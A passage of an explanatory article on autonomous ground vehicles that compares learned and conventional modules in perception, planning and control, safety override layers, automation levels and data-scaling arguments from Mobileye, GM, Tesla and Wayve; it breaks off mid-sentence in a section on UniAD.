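# Learned perception, conventional modules and safety overrides in autonomous ground vehicles

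## What the vehicle computes and which parts are learned

An autonomous ground vehicle is a car, truck or off-road robot whose own computers control its steering, acceleration and braking. Sensors (usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses) feed software that works out where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and where it should go next. The parts of this software are commonly either learned components, which are neural networks trained on data, or conventional modules, which engineers write explicitly as geometry, search, optimization, control laws or rules. Many vehicles also have a safety layer that checks what the driving software proposes and can constrain or replace it. Engineers disagree about how much of the driving should be learned, and about whether the safety layer should be learned as well.

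In the mid-1980s the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot from a US military research programme, followed roads using a formula that picked out road-coloured pixels, which engineers had to retune by hand for different roads and conditions. National Academies Press' *Historical Perspective* compares this with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive and raised on-road speeds from 20 km/h to over 80 km/h by 1991. ALVINN's networks could handle dirt roads after training on paved ones, but a network trained on a road between stretches of tall grass had trouble once the grass was cut and brown. Conventional software still needs manual work for each new condition, and learned software can still fail because of a change that nobody thought relevant.

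### A van stopped in the lane

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a delivery van is stopped in its lane 60 m ahead. If nothing changes, the car will hit the van in four seconds. Stopping 5 m short of the van takes gentle braking, with a constant deceleration of v²/2d = 15²/(2 × 55), or about 2 m/s². Each second of delay leaves 15 m less road for braking, so the required deceleration rises to 2.8 m/s² after one second, 4.5 m/s² after two, and more than 11 m/s² after three, which ordinary tyres cannot deliver.

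Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient guide to what happens in those seconds because its documentation lists each stage's inputs and outputs.

Localization computes the car's position and heading from lidar scans, a stored three-dimensional map, and motion data from the wheels and inertial sensors. In Autoware, as *X-CAR* (2022) describes it, an algorithm looks for the position at which each new scan best fits the map, and a Kalman filter (a standard method for blending uncertain measurements) combines that position with the motion data. None of this is learned. A sideways error of two metres would place the car partly in the next lane on the map.

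Perception uses lidar points, camera images, sometimes radar, the map and the car's position to describe the road, the obstacles and the other road users. A neural network detects objects, and a tracker links the detections from one scan to the next to estimate their velocities. In the format that Autoware's *Perception* specifies, the van is listed as an object with a probability that it exists, a probability for each class (car, truck, bus and so on), a position, a velocity near zero and a shape. Perception also represents the van more crudely, as a cloud of points that do not belong to the ground and as occupied cells in a grid. Those points have no class or velocity, and finding them does not require recognizing a van. The planner may therefore still receive data about the van when the detector fails to recognize it.

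Prediction uses the tracked objects and the map to assign each object one or more future paths, each with a confidence. Autoware treats prediction as the last step of perception, whereas Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, makes it a separate module. The van will most likely stay where it is, but the vehicle would need a different plan if the van were about to pull away. A single scan may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

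The planner chooses the trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point. It receives the route, the map, the car's motion, the objects with their predicted paths and the state of the traffic lights. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory usually covers 10 seconds at intervals of 0.1 seconds. Autoware's default planner consists of rule-based and optimizing modules. One module plans a stop before any obstacle on the path, and another can plan a way around a parked vehicle where the map permits. If the car stays in its lane, its planned speed falls from 15 m/s to zero in a little over seven seconds and remains zero for the rest of the trajectory.

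Control makes the car follow the trajectory. It compares the planned position and speed with the actual ones and computes a steering angle and an acceleration, which an adapter converts into pedal positions. Autoware's *Control component design* assigns steering either to model predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes the next few commands using a model of the car's motion, or to pure pursuit, which steers toward a point a short distance ahead on the path. A PID controller handles speed, responding to the size, accumulation and rate of change of the error.

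The stages run at different rates. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* gives the values below, which its developers observed in a 2023 version and do not treat as requirements. The last column is calculated from these values by division.

| Stage | Updates per second | Road covered between updates at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Localization: match of scan to map | 10 | 1.5 m |
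| Localization: filtered position, as the planner receives it | 50 | 0.3 m |
| Perception and prediction | 10 | 1.5 m |
| Planning | 10 | 1.5 m |
| Control | 33 | 0.45 m |

Many of these stages run on their own timers and use the newest input available instead of waiting for one another, as Autoware's *Task scheduling* explains. *COLA* (2023) found that in Apollo, too, localization and traffic-light detection run at fixed intervals, outside the chain that sets the overall delay. A stage can therefore run on schedule but use old data. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that scan matching on a vehicle running Autoware fell to 7.5 updates per second over ten-minute runs. Faster message transport between the stages cut the delay from sensing to decision by an estimated 232 milliseconds, during which a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 3.5 m.

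Fast control can partly compensate for slow perception. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports closed-loop tests (in which the vehicle's choices change what happens next) of a learned driving system at reduced perception rates. When the vehicle held its last command between perception updates, its driving score collapsed at five updates per second. With a control path that kept making corrections between updates, which added under half a millisecond per cycle, the score barely changed.

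### Trained behaviour and written behaviour

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its weights, often many millions of them. To train a detector, engineers collect sensor recordings in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle. The network processes a recording, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the boxes. If the network gives the van a probability of 0.3, a common loss, the negative logarithm, comes to 1.2; at a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.1. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss, and the training program moves all of them a small step that way:

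new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Training repeats this over a great many examples. Nobody gives the network a definition of a van. The car uses whatever weights reduced the loss.

Driving networks are trained by the same procedure but with different targets. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes two phases. In imitation learning, the network learns to predict what human drivers did in recorded situations. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network using rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother driving, often in simulation, where engineers can stage dangerous events at will. In an end-to-end model, which maps sensor data to a trajectory or to driving commands, the gradient of the driving error propagates back to the layers that process raw images.

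A conventional planner follows steps that a person chose. A rule marks the van as an obstacle on the path and sets a stop point at 55 m. A search might then compare stopping with passing on the left, and discard any candidate that crosses a solid line or comes too close to another vehicle. An optimizer might pick the speed profile with the least jerk among those that don't go beyond the stop point or exceed a braking limit. A reviewer can check each step against a written requirement, and when the car stops in the wrong place, an engineer can find the step responsible.

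A network cannot be reviewed this way. Its program code consists of a few generic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, and contains nothing specific to vans. The behaviour depends on the weights, and no single weight stands for "van" or "stop". A line-by-line check would also need a specification, and no one has managed to write down which patterns of pixels or laser returns amount to a van, which is one reason to train a network. Engineers rely on testing instead, which gives an error rate on the cases they tried. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* names validation as an open problem for single-network driving, and adds that a network trained to imitate people may pick up their habit of not stopping at stop signs.

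Readable code can also fail. The Autonomous Land Vehicle detected obstacles by looking for clusters of points above an assumed ground plane, which worked on fairly flat roads but was inadequate in open terrain. A reviewer could have confirmed every line of that program, because the fault was in the assumption about the ground and not in the code.

Whether a driving system consists of separate modules is also a different question from whether those modules are learned. Autoware labels its default system "rule-based", yet the system's lidar object detectors are neural networks, and users can replace its rule-based planner with a learned one without changing the stages around it. UniAD, a research network, is both modular and end-to-end because it has distinct stages for perception, prediction and planning that its developers trained together.

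### What "higher-level" means for a safety layer

In robotics, "higher-level" often refers to slow, abstract reasoning. The robots of the 1980s and 1990s had planners that might take minutes per cycle, above reflex-like loops that ran several times a second. A safety layer, by contrast, is higher-level because it can overrule the driving software. When their commands conflict, the safety layer's command reaches the brakes. This layer may be far simpler and faster than the software it overrules. The Simplex architecture relies on this arrangement, with a simple, trusted controller that can take over from a complicated one.

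Apollo 3.0 includes a simple safety override, a module called Guardian. It lets control signals through while a separate monitor reports that all modules are working. If the monitor detects a failure, Guardian blocks the signals and stops the car. It brings the car to a slow stop if the ultrasonic sensors work and detect no obstacle, and brakes hard if they do not respond. Guardian reacts to malfunctions, so a detector that runs normally but misses a van would not trigger it.

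Safety layers intervene in three ways. A veto with a fallback replaces the proposed action with a prepared behaviour, such as braking in the lane or pulling over. If the planner's trajectory runs through the van at 15 m/s, the layer rejects it and brakes. A correction keeps the proposal but changes its values. If a trajectory brakes at 1.5 m/s², the car would need 75 m to stop, so the layer raises the deceleration until the car stops in time. An advance restriction, such as a speed cap, limits what the driving software may propose before any danger appears. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car takes 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s and 10 m from 10 m/s, so a lower cap shortens the stopping distance even for obstacles that the sensors have not yet detected.

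Autoware has all three. The gate between its controller and the vehicle can switch to emergency commands, and it also trims abnormal values such as a sudden steering change. Autoware's *Planning* specifies that the planner receives a maximum velocity from the operator. Vetoes and corrections count as overrides because they act on a proposal that already exists. An override of an action that would have been safe is a false intervention. For example, a layer might brake hard for an empty plastic bag, which may endanger the driver behind.

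### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

How much depends on the safety layer varies with who else is responsible for the driving. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving features into six levels:

- Level 0: the person does all the sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking belongs here, since it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.
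- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the system handles both steering and speed, while the driver supervises and must step in. If the car does not brake for the van, the driver has to.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and a person must be ready to take over on request. The system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, so with the van four seconds away it cannot simply hand over the problem.
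- Level 4: the system also performs the fallback and must be able to bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, with no help from a person.
- Level 5: as Level 4, without the limits on where and when.

The levels describe the roles that designers intended, not how well a system drives. The standard describes them as "nominal rather than ordinal", but *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still use them as a ranking. A level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car may operate at Level 2 on one street and Level 4 on another. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can perform nearly the whole driving task in a city but leaves a human supervisor responsible. The industry calls such products "L2++", which is not an SAE level.

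The "limited conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 make up the operational design domain, which are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. That is about 11 m/s, so the car in the example above would be outside that domain. Designers can narrow the domain to exclude situations that the software handles badly, but the vehicle can then go to fewer places.

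Within any such domain, engineers still have to decide which parts of the system to learn and what should supervise them. Some favour learned perception with a conventional planner, whose decisions they can trace and test against written requirements. Others would train everything from sensors to trajectory together, so that every stage is adjusted to reduce driving errors. A third group accepts a learned driver only if a simple conventional controller can overrule it. A fourth would use a learned safety layer as well, because they think hand-written checks cannot recognize enough of the important hazards.

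## The case for learned perception with conventional planning

Engineers who favour learned perception with a conventional planner would train a network to find pedestrians, because nobody has written a rule for identifying which pixels make up a pedestrian. They would calculate the car's stopping distance from its speed and deceleration. A network could learn stopping distances too, but it would need data to approximate a formula that engineers already have.

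Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who lead the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defend this division of labour. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), they compare it to the way ChatGPT multiplies 3456 by 3678, where the language model writes a short program and ordinary code does the arithmetic.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz base their argument on the statistical distinction between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a model is too restricted to represent reality. Variance is the error from fitting a particular set of examples too closely, and more data reduces it. A fixed description of the scene between perception and planning adds bias, because the planner never receives anything that the description has no field for. But it also gives each module a smaller problem to learn. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say that each module then needs "exponentially" less data than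 a single large network, but they give no measurement. They consider the added bias tolerable because Waymo's engineered system drives safely with it. They also point out that an end-to-end model has bias too, since it has to fit on the car's computer.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's best example is a tractor parked beside the road. A network trained only on driving commands learns about tractors from the few that force the car to slow down or swerve, while one trained to list every vehicle in view also learns from those on the shoulder. This is a good reason to label objects, but it has no bearing on how the planner should work. They acknowledge that an end-to-end model with an extra output that lists vehicles gets the same benefit.

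### Choosing a technique for each module

Whether a module should be a learned network or written code depends on five things. If engineers can state what a correct output is, they can often write code that produces it; otherwise they need examples. There must be enough of these examples, with reliable labels. A network is less risky where the vehicle can check its output while driving, because it can catch a wrong output before the output affects the brakes. The module must also run fast enough. A controller that updates 33 times a second has about 30 milliseconds per cycle, which is ample for a formula but may be too short for a large network. Finally, the more harm an error can do, the more engineers want a guaranteed limit on it, which is easier to get from written code.

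The table applies these criteria to the main stages, using the update rates that Autoware's developers observed.

| Task | Can engineers specify it? | Training data | Can the vehicle check the output? | Updates per second | Cost of an error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Yes: fit the scan to the map | Not needed | Yes: the misfit is measurable | 10–50 | Car drives in the wrong lane | Conventional |
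| Object detection | No | Large labelled sets | Partly, against other sensors | 10 | Collision with a missed object | Learned |
| Obstacle grid | Mostly: points above the ground | Not needed | Partly, against the next scan | 10 | Collision, or braking for nothing | Conventional |
| Prediction | Only the physics | Plentiful: the next few seconds supply the answer | Only afterwards | 10 | Late or needless braking | Learned, within physical limits |
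| Planning | Distances and road rules, but not courtesy | Human driving, with several right answers | Yes, given the perceived scene | 10 | Collision | Conventional |
| Control | Yes | Easy to record | Yes: the deviation is measurable | 33 | Swerving or instability | Conventional |

Whether planning should be conventional or learned is disputed. Right of way has a written definition, but nobody has written down how far to edge forward at a crowded junction, and a network can learn this from the many examples in recordings of human drivers. Trajectories are also easy to check, which weakens the case for a conventional planner. A network can propose a trajectory, and simple geometry can then confirm that it misses every listed obstacle.

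### From detections to steering and braking

In this example, the van is again stopped 60 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the car is allowed to pass it on the left.

The software first builds an obstacle map, a grid of cells perhaps 20 cm wide. A van 5 m long and 2 m wide covers 250 of them. Each cell holds the logarithm of the odds that something occupies it, so the software can combine evidence by addition:

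new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that a cell is occupied, based on a single scan. A cell that starts at even odds reaches a probability of 0.93 after three scans with p = 0.7. At ten scans a second, that takes 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 4.5 m. The software then widens every obstacle by half the car's width, so the car can be represented as a point in the search.

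Next comes the path search. The standard method, A*, explores a grid in order of g + h, where g is the cost of reaching a cell and h is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. Its paths have corners that no car can follow. Hybrid A*, which a Stanford University team used in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless cars, fixes this by storing an exact position and heading in each cell it reaches:

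1. Take the unexplored state with the lowest g + h.
2. Simulate short arcs from it at several steering angles. Over a distance d, a car with wheelbase L and steering angle δ turns by (d/L) tan δ. With d = 2 m, L = 2.8 m and δ = 10°, that is about 7°.
3. Discard arcs that touch an occupied cell. Charge the others for length, for reversing, for changes of steering and for passing close to obstacles.
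4. Round each new position and heading to a cell, and keep the new state only if it is cheaper than the one already there.
5. Stop when a state reaches the goal.

The estimate h is the length of the shortest drivable curve to the goal ignoring obstacles, or of the shortest path around the obstacles if the car could turn on the spot, whichever is longer. Neither length overestimates the true value, so h doesn't either, and using the larger one guides the search better than using either alone. Keeping only one state per cell makes the search fast, but it may miss the best path.

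This search ignores time. The 10° arc has a radius of 16 m. Driving it at 5 m/s produces a sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s², but at 15 m/s this would rise to 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can supply. Hybrid A* therefore suits car parks and blocked streets. Planners for open roads commonly choose among smooth curves that follow the lane.

Trajectory optimization adds the speeds and smooths the path. If the oncoming lane turns out to be busy and the car has to stop, an optimizer can choose a position s, speed v, acceleration a and jerk j (the rate of change of acceleration) for each time step i by solving

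minimize Σ [w₁(vᵢ − v_desired)² + w₂aᵢ² + w₃jᵢ²]

subject to sᵢ ≤ 55 m, vᵢ ≥ 0 and limits on aᵢ and jᵢ.

Engineers usually tune the weights w by hand to set how much progress and comfort matter. Because the objective is quadratic and the limits are linear, a standard solver either finds the best profile or reports that none exists, in which case the vehicle can switch to emergency braking. For example, if the deceleration builds up and eases off symmetrically at 2 m/s³, the car stops in 7.3 seconds with a peak deceleration of about 2.5 m/s².

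Steering around the van is a harder problem. Passing on either side may be fine, but the average of the two paths goes through the van. An optimizer that starts on one side generally stays there, so the path search has to pick a side before the optimizer runs.

The controller turns the planned path into commands. In pure pursuit, the car steers along an arc towards a target point on the path. If the point is a distance ℓ ahead and y to the side, the arc has curvature 2y/ℓ². A point 10 m ahead and 0.5 m to the left requires an arc of 100 m radius and a steering angle of about 1.6°.

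### What the interfaces discard

Each step passes on a simpler description than it received. Suppose the detector gives a van a probability of 0.45 and the software keeps only objects above 0.5. The software drops the van, but at 0.55 it would keep the van and treat it as certain. Either way, the planner receives no information about how uncertain the detection was. Some systems forward the probability, but they still have to apply a threshold eventually if their search accepts only free or occupied cells.

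Unusual objects are harder to handle because some, such as a mattress or a fallen motorcyclist, may fit none of the detector's classes. The obstacle grid can still contain them, but without a class the planner cannot distinguish a concrete block from an empty plastic bag. A list of boxes also has no field for cues such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder before stepping out.

The prediction module may output several possible futures, including one with a 20% probability in which the van pulls away. A planner that uses only the most likely future does not account for that possibility, but if the plan must be safe in every future, the car may never move. The optimizer receives one side to pass on and does not evaluate the other. The controller receives positions and speeds without the reasons for them, so if the car drifts 30 cm wide, the controller cannot determine whether the car is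 using spare room or about to hit the van's mirror.

It is uncertain how much performance is lost in practice when information is dropped between modules. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives this information loss as a reason to train everything together but does not measure it. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo trained models on boxes, road lines and traffic-light states instead of raw sensor data. The prediction loss levelled off as the models grew, and the Waymo team suspect that the limited perception data is one of several causes. Experiments that swap planners while holding perception fixed compare the planners, so they do not measure the effect of losing information between modules.

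### Vehicles that combined the two

Combining neural networks with hand-written rules is an old idea. In *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance*, Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe (1991) paired the steering network ALVINN with a map, because a network that keeps to the road cannot choose a destination. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes several networks running in parallel, each trained for one kind of road or for avoiding obstacles, and each proposing a steering direction. A person had marked the map with trigger lines, for instance where a one-lane road widened to two. When the vehicle crossed a line, a rule-based arbitrator switched to the matching network. At intersections, the arbitrator followed the map. If the obstacle network proposed a sharp turn, that turn took priority over everything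 else.

The van drove half a mile through a suburb, crossed three intersections, swerved around parked cars and stopped one metre from its goal. It depended heavily on the map, because without one a road-following network at a fork could steer towards one branch and then the other until the van left the road. Pomerleau acknowledged that the system needed both a detailed route and an accurate position. The networks also produced steering directions, so they did more than perceive.

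The off-road robot of Sermanet, Hadsell and colleagues (2009), in *A Multi-Range Architecture for Collision-Free Off-Road Robot Navigation*, came closer to the modern division. It weighed 109 kg, moved at up to 1.3 m/s and relied on four cameras to see obstacles. Three modules judged where it could drive:

| Module | Range | Image size | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stereo | 5 m | 160 × 120 | 5–10 per second |
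| Stereo that supplied training labels | 12 m | – | – |
| Convolutional network | 100 m or more | 512 × 384 | 1 per second |

Stereo vision computes distance by comparing images from two cameras, and on this robot it stopped being useful beyond 15 to 20 m. The network was not limited to that range, but it had to be trained on the appearance of passable ground in each new place. As the robot drove, its 12 m stereo module labelled nearby patches as ground or obstacle, and the last layer of the network was trained on those labels. The network then classified similar-looking patches much farther away.

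Everything downstream of the network was conventional. The map summed the network's confidences for five classes in each cell and converted them to a cost only when planning began, so no threshold discarded early uncertainty. Once a second, Dijkstra's algorithm, a search without A*'s estimate h, found the lowest-cost route from every cell to the goal. A faster planner combined those routes with a library of manoeuvres recorded from earlier driving and sent 20 wheel commands per second.

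An early experiment shows why the team separated fast and slow perception. The robot had to avoid an obstacle near its start and then a dead end of hay bales. The network was not ready, so the team used a longer-range stereo module in its place. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Arrangement | Time to goal | Collisions per run | Dead-end entries per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast module only | 26.2 s | 0 | 1 |
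| Fast and long-range modules in parallel | 19 s | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fast and long-range modules in series | 32.1 s | 1.4 | 0 |

In series, each command had to wait for the slow module, and the delay from camera to motor rose from 0.3 to 0.65 seconds.

With the network installed, the complete robot finished a wooded course in an average of 114 seconds without help. The programme's reference software from 2004 took 365 seconds and needed two human interventions per run. When Sermanet and colleagues switched the network off, their robot took 124 seconds, so nearly all of the improvement came from fast stereo and the recorded manoeuvres. The remaining ten seconds could be chance, because the robot made only two runs with the network and one without it. On another course, about 300 m long, each system made one run, and the full system took 254 seconds against 504 for the reference software. The network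 recognized a field of tall grass from far away, while the reference robot drove up to the grass and got stuck.

In a more recent off-road robot, learning has moved further into planning. *Using perception cues for context-aware navigation in dynamic outdoor environments* (Wigness, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) describes a small military vehicle built by the US Army Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University. Its obstacle grid is conventional and treats a lidar point as ground if it lies close to the lowest point in its vertical column, and as an obstacle otherwise. Perception modules identify terrain, pedestrians and people carrying rifles, and these detections switch the robot between three learned behaviours: choosing good terrain, moving politely among people, and hiding. Some of these behaviours come from inverse optimal control, which infers from demonstrations what costs the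 demonstrator was minimizing. The robot still picks the lowest-cost path, but nobody sets those costs by hand. Perception errors also matter more in this design, because misreading a scene can trigger the wrong behaviour.

### Compound AI at Mobileye and General Motors

The current commercial name for combining learned and hand-written components is "compound AI". Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) defines it as several specialized models working together, and bases it on modularity, redundancy and abstraction. Modularity lets separate teams improve sensing, planning and control independently. Redundancy comes from overlapping cameras, radar, lidar and a crowd-sourced map, which Mobileye fuses with a three-part scheme. Abstraction covers whatever doesn't need to be learned, above all Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and right of way.

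General Motors uses the same name for a different design. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), written by the director of the company's onboard autonomy work, describes shared networks that encode the sensor data and decoders that turn the result into readable tracks and maps. A trajectory generator receives these along with embeddings, the long lists of numbers that the networks use internally, so a detail that the tracks and maps leave out can still affect the driving. Written guardrails then check the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Training uses trajectory errors to adjust the shared networks. GM's planner is therefore partly learned, and the design has as much in common with an end-to-end model as with Mobileye's modules.

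The two companies also disagree about rare cases. Agarwal says modular systems are easy to inspect and test but generalize poorly to new places and rare cases, and that end-to-end training has the opposite strengths. Mobileye says rare cases are where end-to-end training fails. Neither company's post reports measurements of how the two approaches handle rare cases.

Mobileye and GM both have products at stake. Mobileye sells the modular approach to carmakers, and its 2024 post contrasts that approach with Tesla's. According to its *Autonomous Driving* news page, Mobileye announced its own robotaxi business on 16 June 2026, three weeks after publishing its main argument about rare events. GM plans to base every driving product, from basic assistance to driverless cars, on one system. The companies' descriptions of their own designs are useful, but their claims about rivals' designs need outside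 evidence.

### Does learning slow down in the tail?

Most driving is routine, and the dangerous remainder consists of many situations that are each very rare, which engineers call the long tail. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrated the problem in 2024 with a hypothetical system that has 1,000 different failures left, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Together they cause one failure per million hours. Mobileye's target for driving without supervision is one per ten million hours, so engineers must remove about 900 of the 1,000. A million cars each driving an hour a day would encounter one failure a day, and they conclude that the work would take around three years.

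That estimate is too short even under its own assumptions. Each repair makes the next failure rarer, and when k failures remain, the average wait for the next one is 1,000/k days. The waits from 1,000 failures down to 101 add up to about 2,300 days, or more than six years. The total also depends on fleet size, and ten million cars would need less than eight months. According to the post, nobody knows the real shape of the tail.

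Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, offer a more general argument. They imagine a small network for which 90% of the training examples are a common situation with two equally good actions. Each recording shows only one of the two. Even a network that already gives both actions a probability of one half gets pushed towards whichever action the latest recording contains. These pushes cancel on average, but their sum wanders like a random walk. A rare situation with probability p, by contrast, always pushes in the same direction. After T training steps on inputs with d dimensions,

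signal ≈ pT, noise ≈ √(T/d), signal/noise ≈ p√(Td)

so reliable learning needs T of at least about 1/(dp²). With d = 1,000, a situation that makes up one example in a million needs a billion examples, among which it appears 1,000 times. A situation ten times rarer needs 100 billion examples and has to appear 10,000 times.

They then assume that the i-th most common rare situation has a probability proportional to 1/i^β. To bring the total probability of unlearned situations down to ε, the network needs

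T ≳ 1 / (d · ε^(2β/(β−1)))

For β = 2, the exponent is 4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For the heavier tail of β = 1.25, the exponent is 10, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much. Rarity alone accounts for part of this. Even without noise, a learner would have to see each situation once, which requires T of about 1/p. For β = 1.25, such a learner would need 32 times as much data to halve its error.

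As real-world support, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models, saying that error falls with the amount of data T as T^(−α), with α below 0.1. At 0.1, a hundredfold improvement would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), instead models the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and E is a floor that scaling can't remove. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted exponents as about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives 0.35 for both. With a data exponent between 0.28 and 0.35, shrinking the data term a hundredfold takes roughly 500,000 to 14 million times as much data, which is still a lot but at least a trillion times less than Mobileye's exponent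 implies.

Measurements on driving also give larger exponents. Naumann and colleagues trained a simple camera-to-trajectory network on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, and its position error fell towards a floor with an exponent of about 0.4. The exponent was 0.35 for lane changes, which made up 3% of the data, and 0.41 for lane keeping. This is consistent with rarer behaviour improving more slowly, although lane changes are not rare enough to be tail events. Even so, a further 5% improvement would take an estimated 273,000 additional hours, because the floor is only about 7% below the error already reached. A larger network matched that error with about 3,000 hours, so the smaller network's size was part of the limit. In closed-loop tests on simulated highways, however, the distance between failures stopped growing at about 1 km once training passed 256 hours.

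Baniodeh and colleagues got a better closed-loop result at Waymo. They trained 84 models on nearly half a million hours of human driving and adapted a series of them to control a simulated car. The number of failed scenarios fell as a power law in training compute. A scenario counted as failed if the car collided or made much more or less progress than a human driver had. But they counted failures across a varied set of scenarios, and neither study tracked a particular rare event as the data grew, so neither directly contradicts the tail argument.

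The argument's assumptions are a more serious weakness. In the mathematical model, the correct answer for each rare situation is arbitrary, as if set by a coin toss, so learning one situation does not help with another. On a road, a network that has learned to avoid fallen branches and fallen bicycles may well have learned something about fallen motorcyclists. The noise estimate is also incomplete. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the neurons that handle rare situations output zero for common ones. Neurons of this type pass on no gradient when they output zero, so near that solution the common examples no longer disturb their weights. The random walk operates only while those neurons still respond to common examples, and the post does not show how long that lasts.

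Under the formula, making a rare situation ten times more frequent in the training data cuts the required number of steps a hundredfold. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. Mobileye also adds rare scenarios. In the companion post *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe Meteor, an AI agent that examines a failure, proposes a description of it, searches millions of hours of recordings for similar cases and checks whether the network fails on those as well. If it does, Meteor feeds the cases back into training. The aim is to minimize the loss on the worst scenario the agent can describe, rather than the average loss. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* adds Genario, a simulator that targets such scenarios.

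The companion post's worked example is a network that overlooks pedestrians whose legs or heads are hidden, which is a failure of perception, the part of the vehicle that Mobileye itself would train. But a partly hidden pedestrian has one correct label, while a driving situation may have several correct actions, so the noise in the tail argument should be smaller for perception. This favours training on labelled objects, but not conventional planning in particular, since developers of end-to-end models can add the same labels and search for the same rare cases. A conventional planner also fails in rare cases. If its rules forbid crossing a solid line and a fallen tree blocks the lane, the car will wait until somebody changes the rule or moves the tree.

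## The case for learning everything from sensors to trajectory

A human driver who finds a fallen tree in the lane crosses the solid line if they can see that nothing is coming. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gives a milder example in the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), in which a large puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road. A rule to avoid puddles conflicts with a rule to stay out of the oncoming lane, so engineers need a third rule to settle the conflict. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether the cameras can see far enough to tell.

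Engineers could add visibility to the planner's cost function, but the puddle is only one of many conflicts. Twenty considerations form 190 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or four considerations at once. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy explains that Tesla used explicit modules because they were easier to debug, and dropped them because it found human preferences too hard to write down. Even the best moment to start braking for an obstacle depends partly on comfort and changes with speed. Recordings of human drivers already contain these preferences.

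Elluswamy also thinks that the interface between perception and planning loses too much information. In one clip a Tesla waits for the last of a line of chickens to cross, and in another it backs up and drives around some stationary geese. The birds' leg movements show which ones mean to cross, and in an end-to-end model such details can reach the layers that choose the trajectory. In a highway clip, the car brakes at about 4 m/s² while a vehicle ahead is still skidding, before that vehicle hits the barrier and bounces back. Tesla picked these clips, so they show that the network can behave this way but not how often it does.

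Both Tesla and Wayve, a British company that sells a learned driver to carmakers, expect a single model to keep improving with more data and computing power. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. At that rate, an event that happens once in ten million hours would occur somewhere in the fleet every two or three days. Tesla cannot store all of this data, so it keeps only the clips that set off a trigger, for instance when the network's prediction differs from what happened next.

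Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, puts more weight on variety in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve trains on data from many countries, vehicles and sensor arrangements. When it expanded from the UK to the US, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10% of its best performance, and it then needed much less for Germany. Kendall reports almost uniform safety and comfort across countries, but more trouble with road signs and navigation. These are the company's own figures. NVIDIA's scaling experiments are a reason for caution, because more data kept reducing a network's position error long after its closed-loop results had stopped improving. Elluswamy similarly warns that excellent scores on recorded drives may not carry over to the road.

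Critics object that nobody can debug such a network. Elluswamy answers that engineers can have the same network produce extra outputs, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words. But an extra output can be right while the trajectory is wrong, because the network need not base one on the other. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls it unclear whether the improvements in driving models that use language come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts.

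### From camera images to a trajectory in UniAD

Tesla and Wayve have published few details of their networks, so the research model UniAD is a better guide to how the parts fit together. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, connected its stages with "queries", where a conventional system would pass boxes. A query is a list of 256 numbers that represents one thing, such as a vehicle. Each stage updates its queries by attention, which in simplified form is

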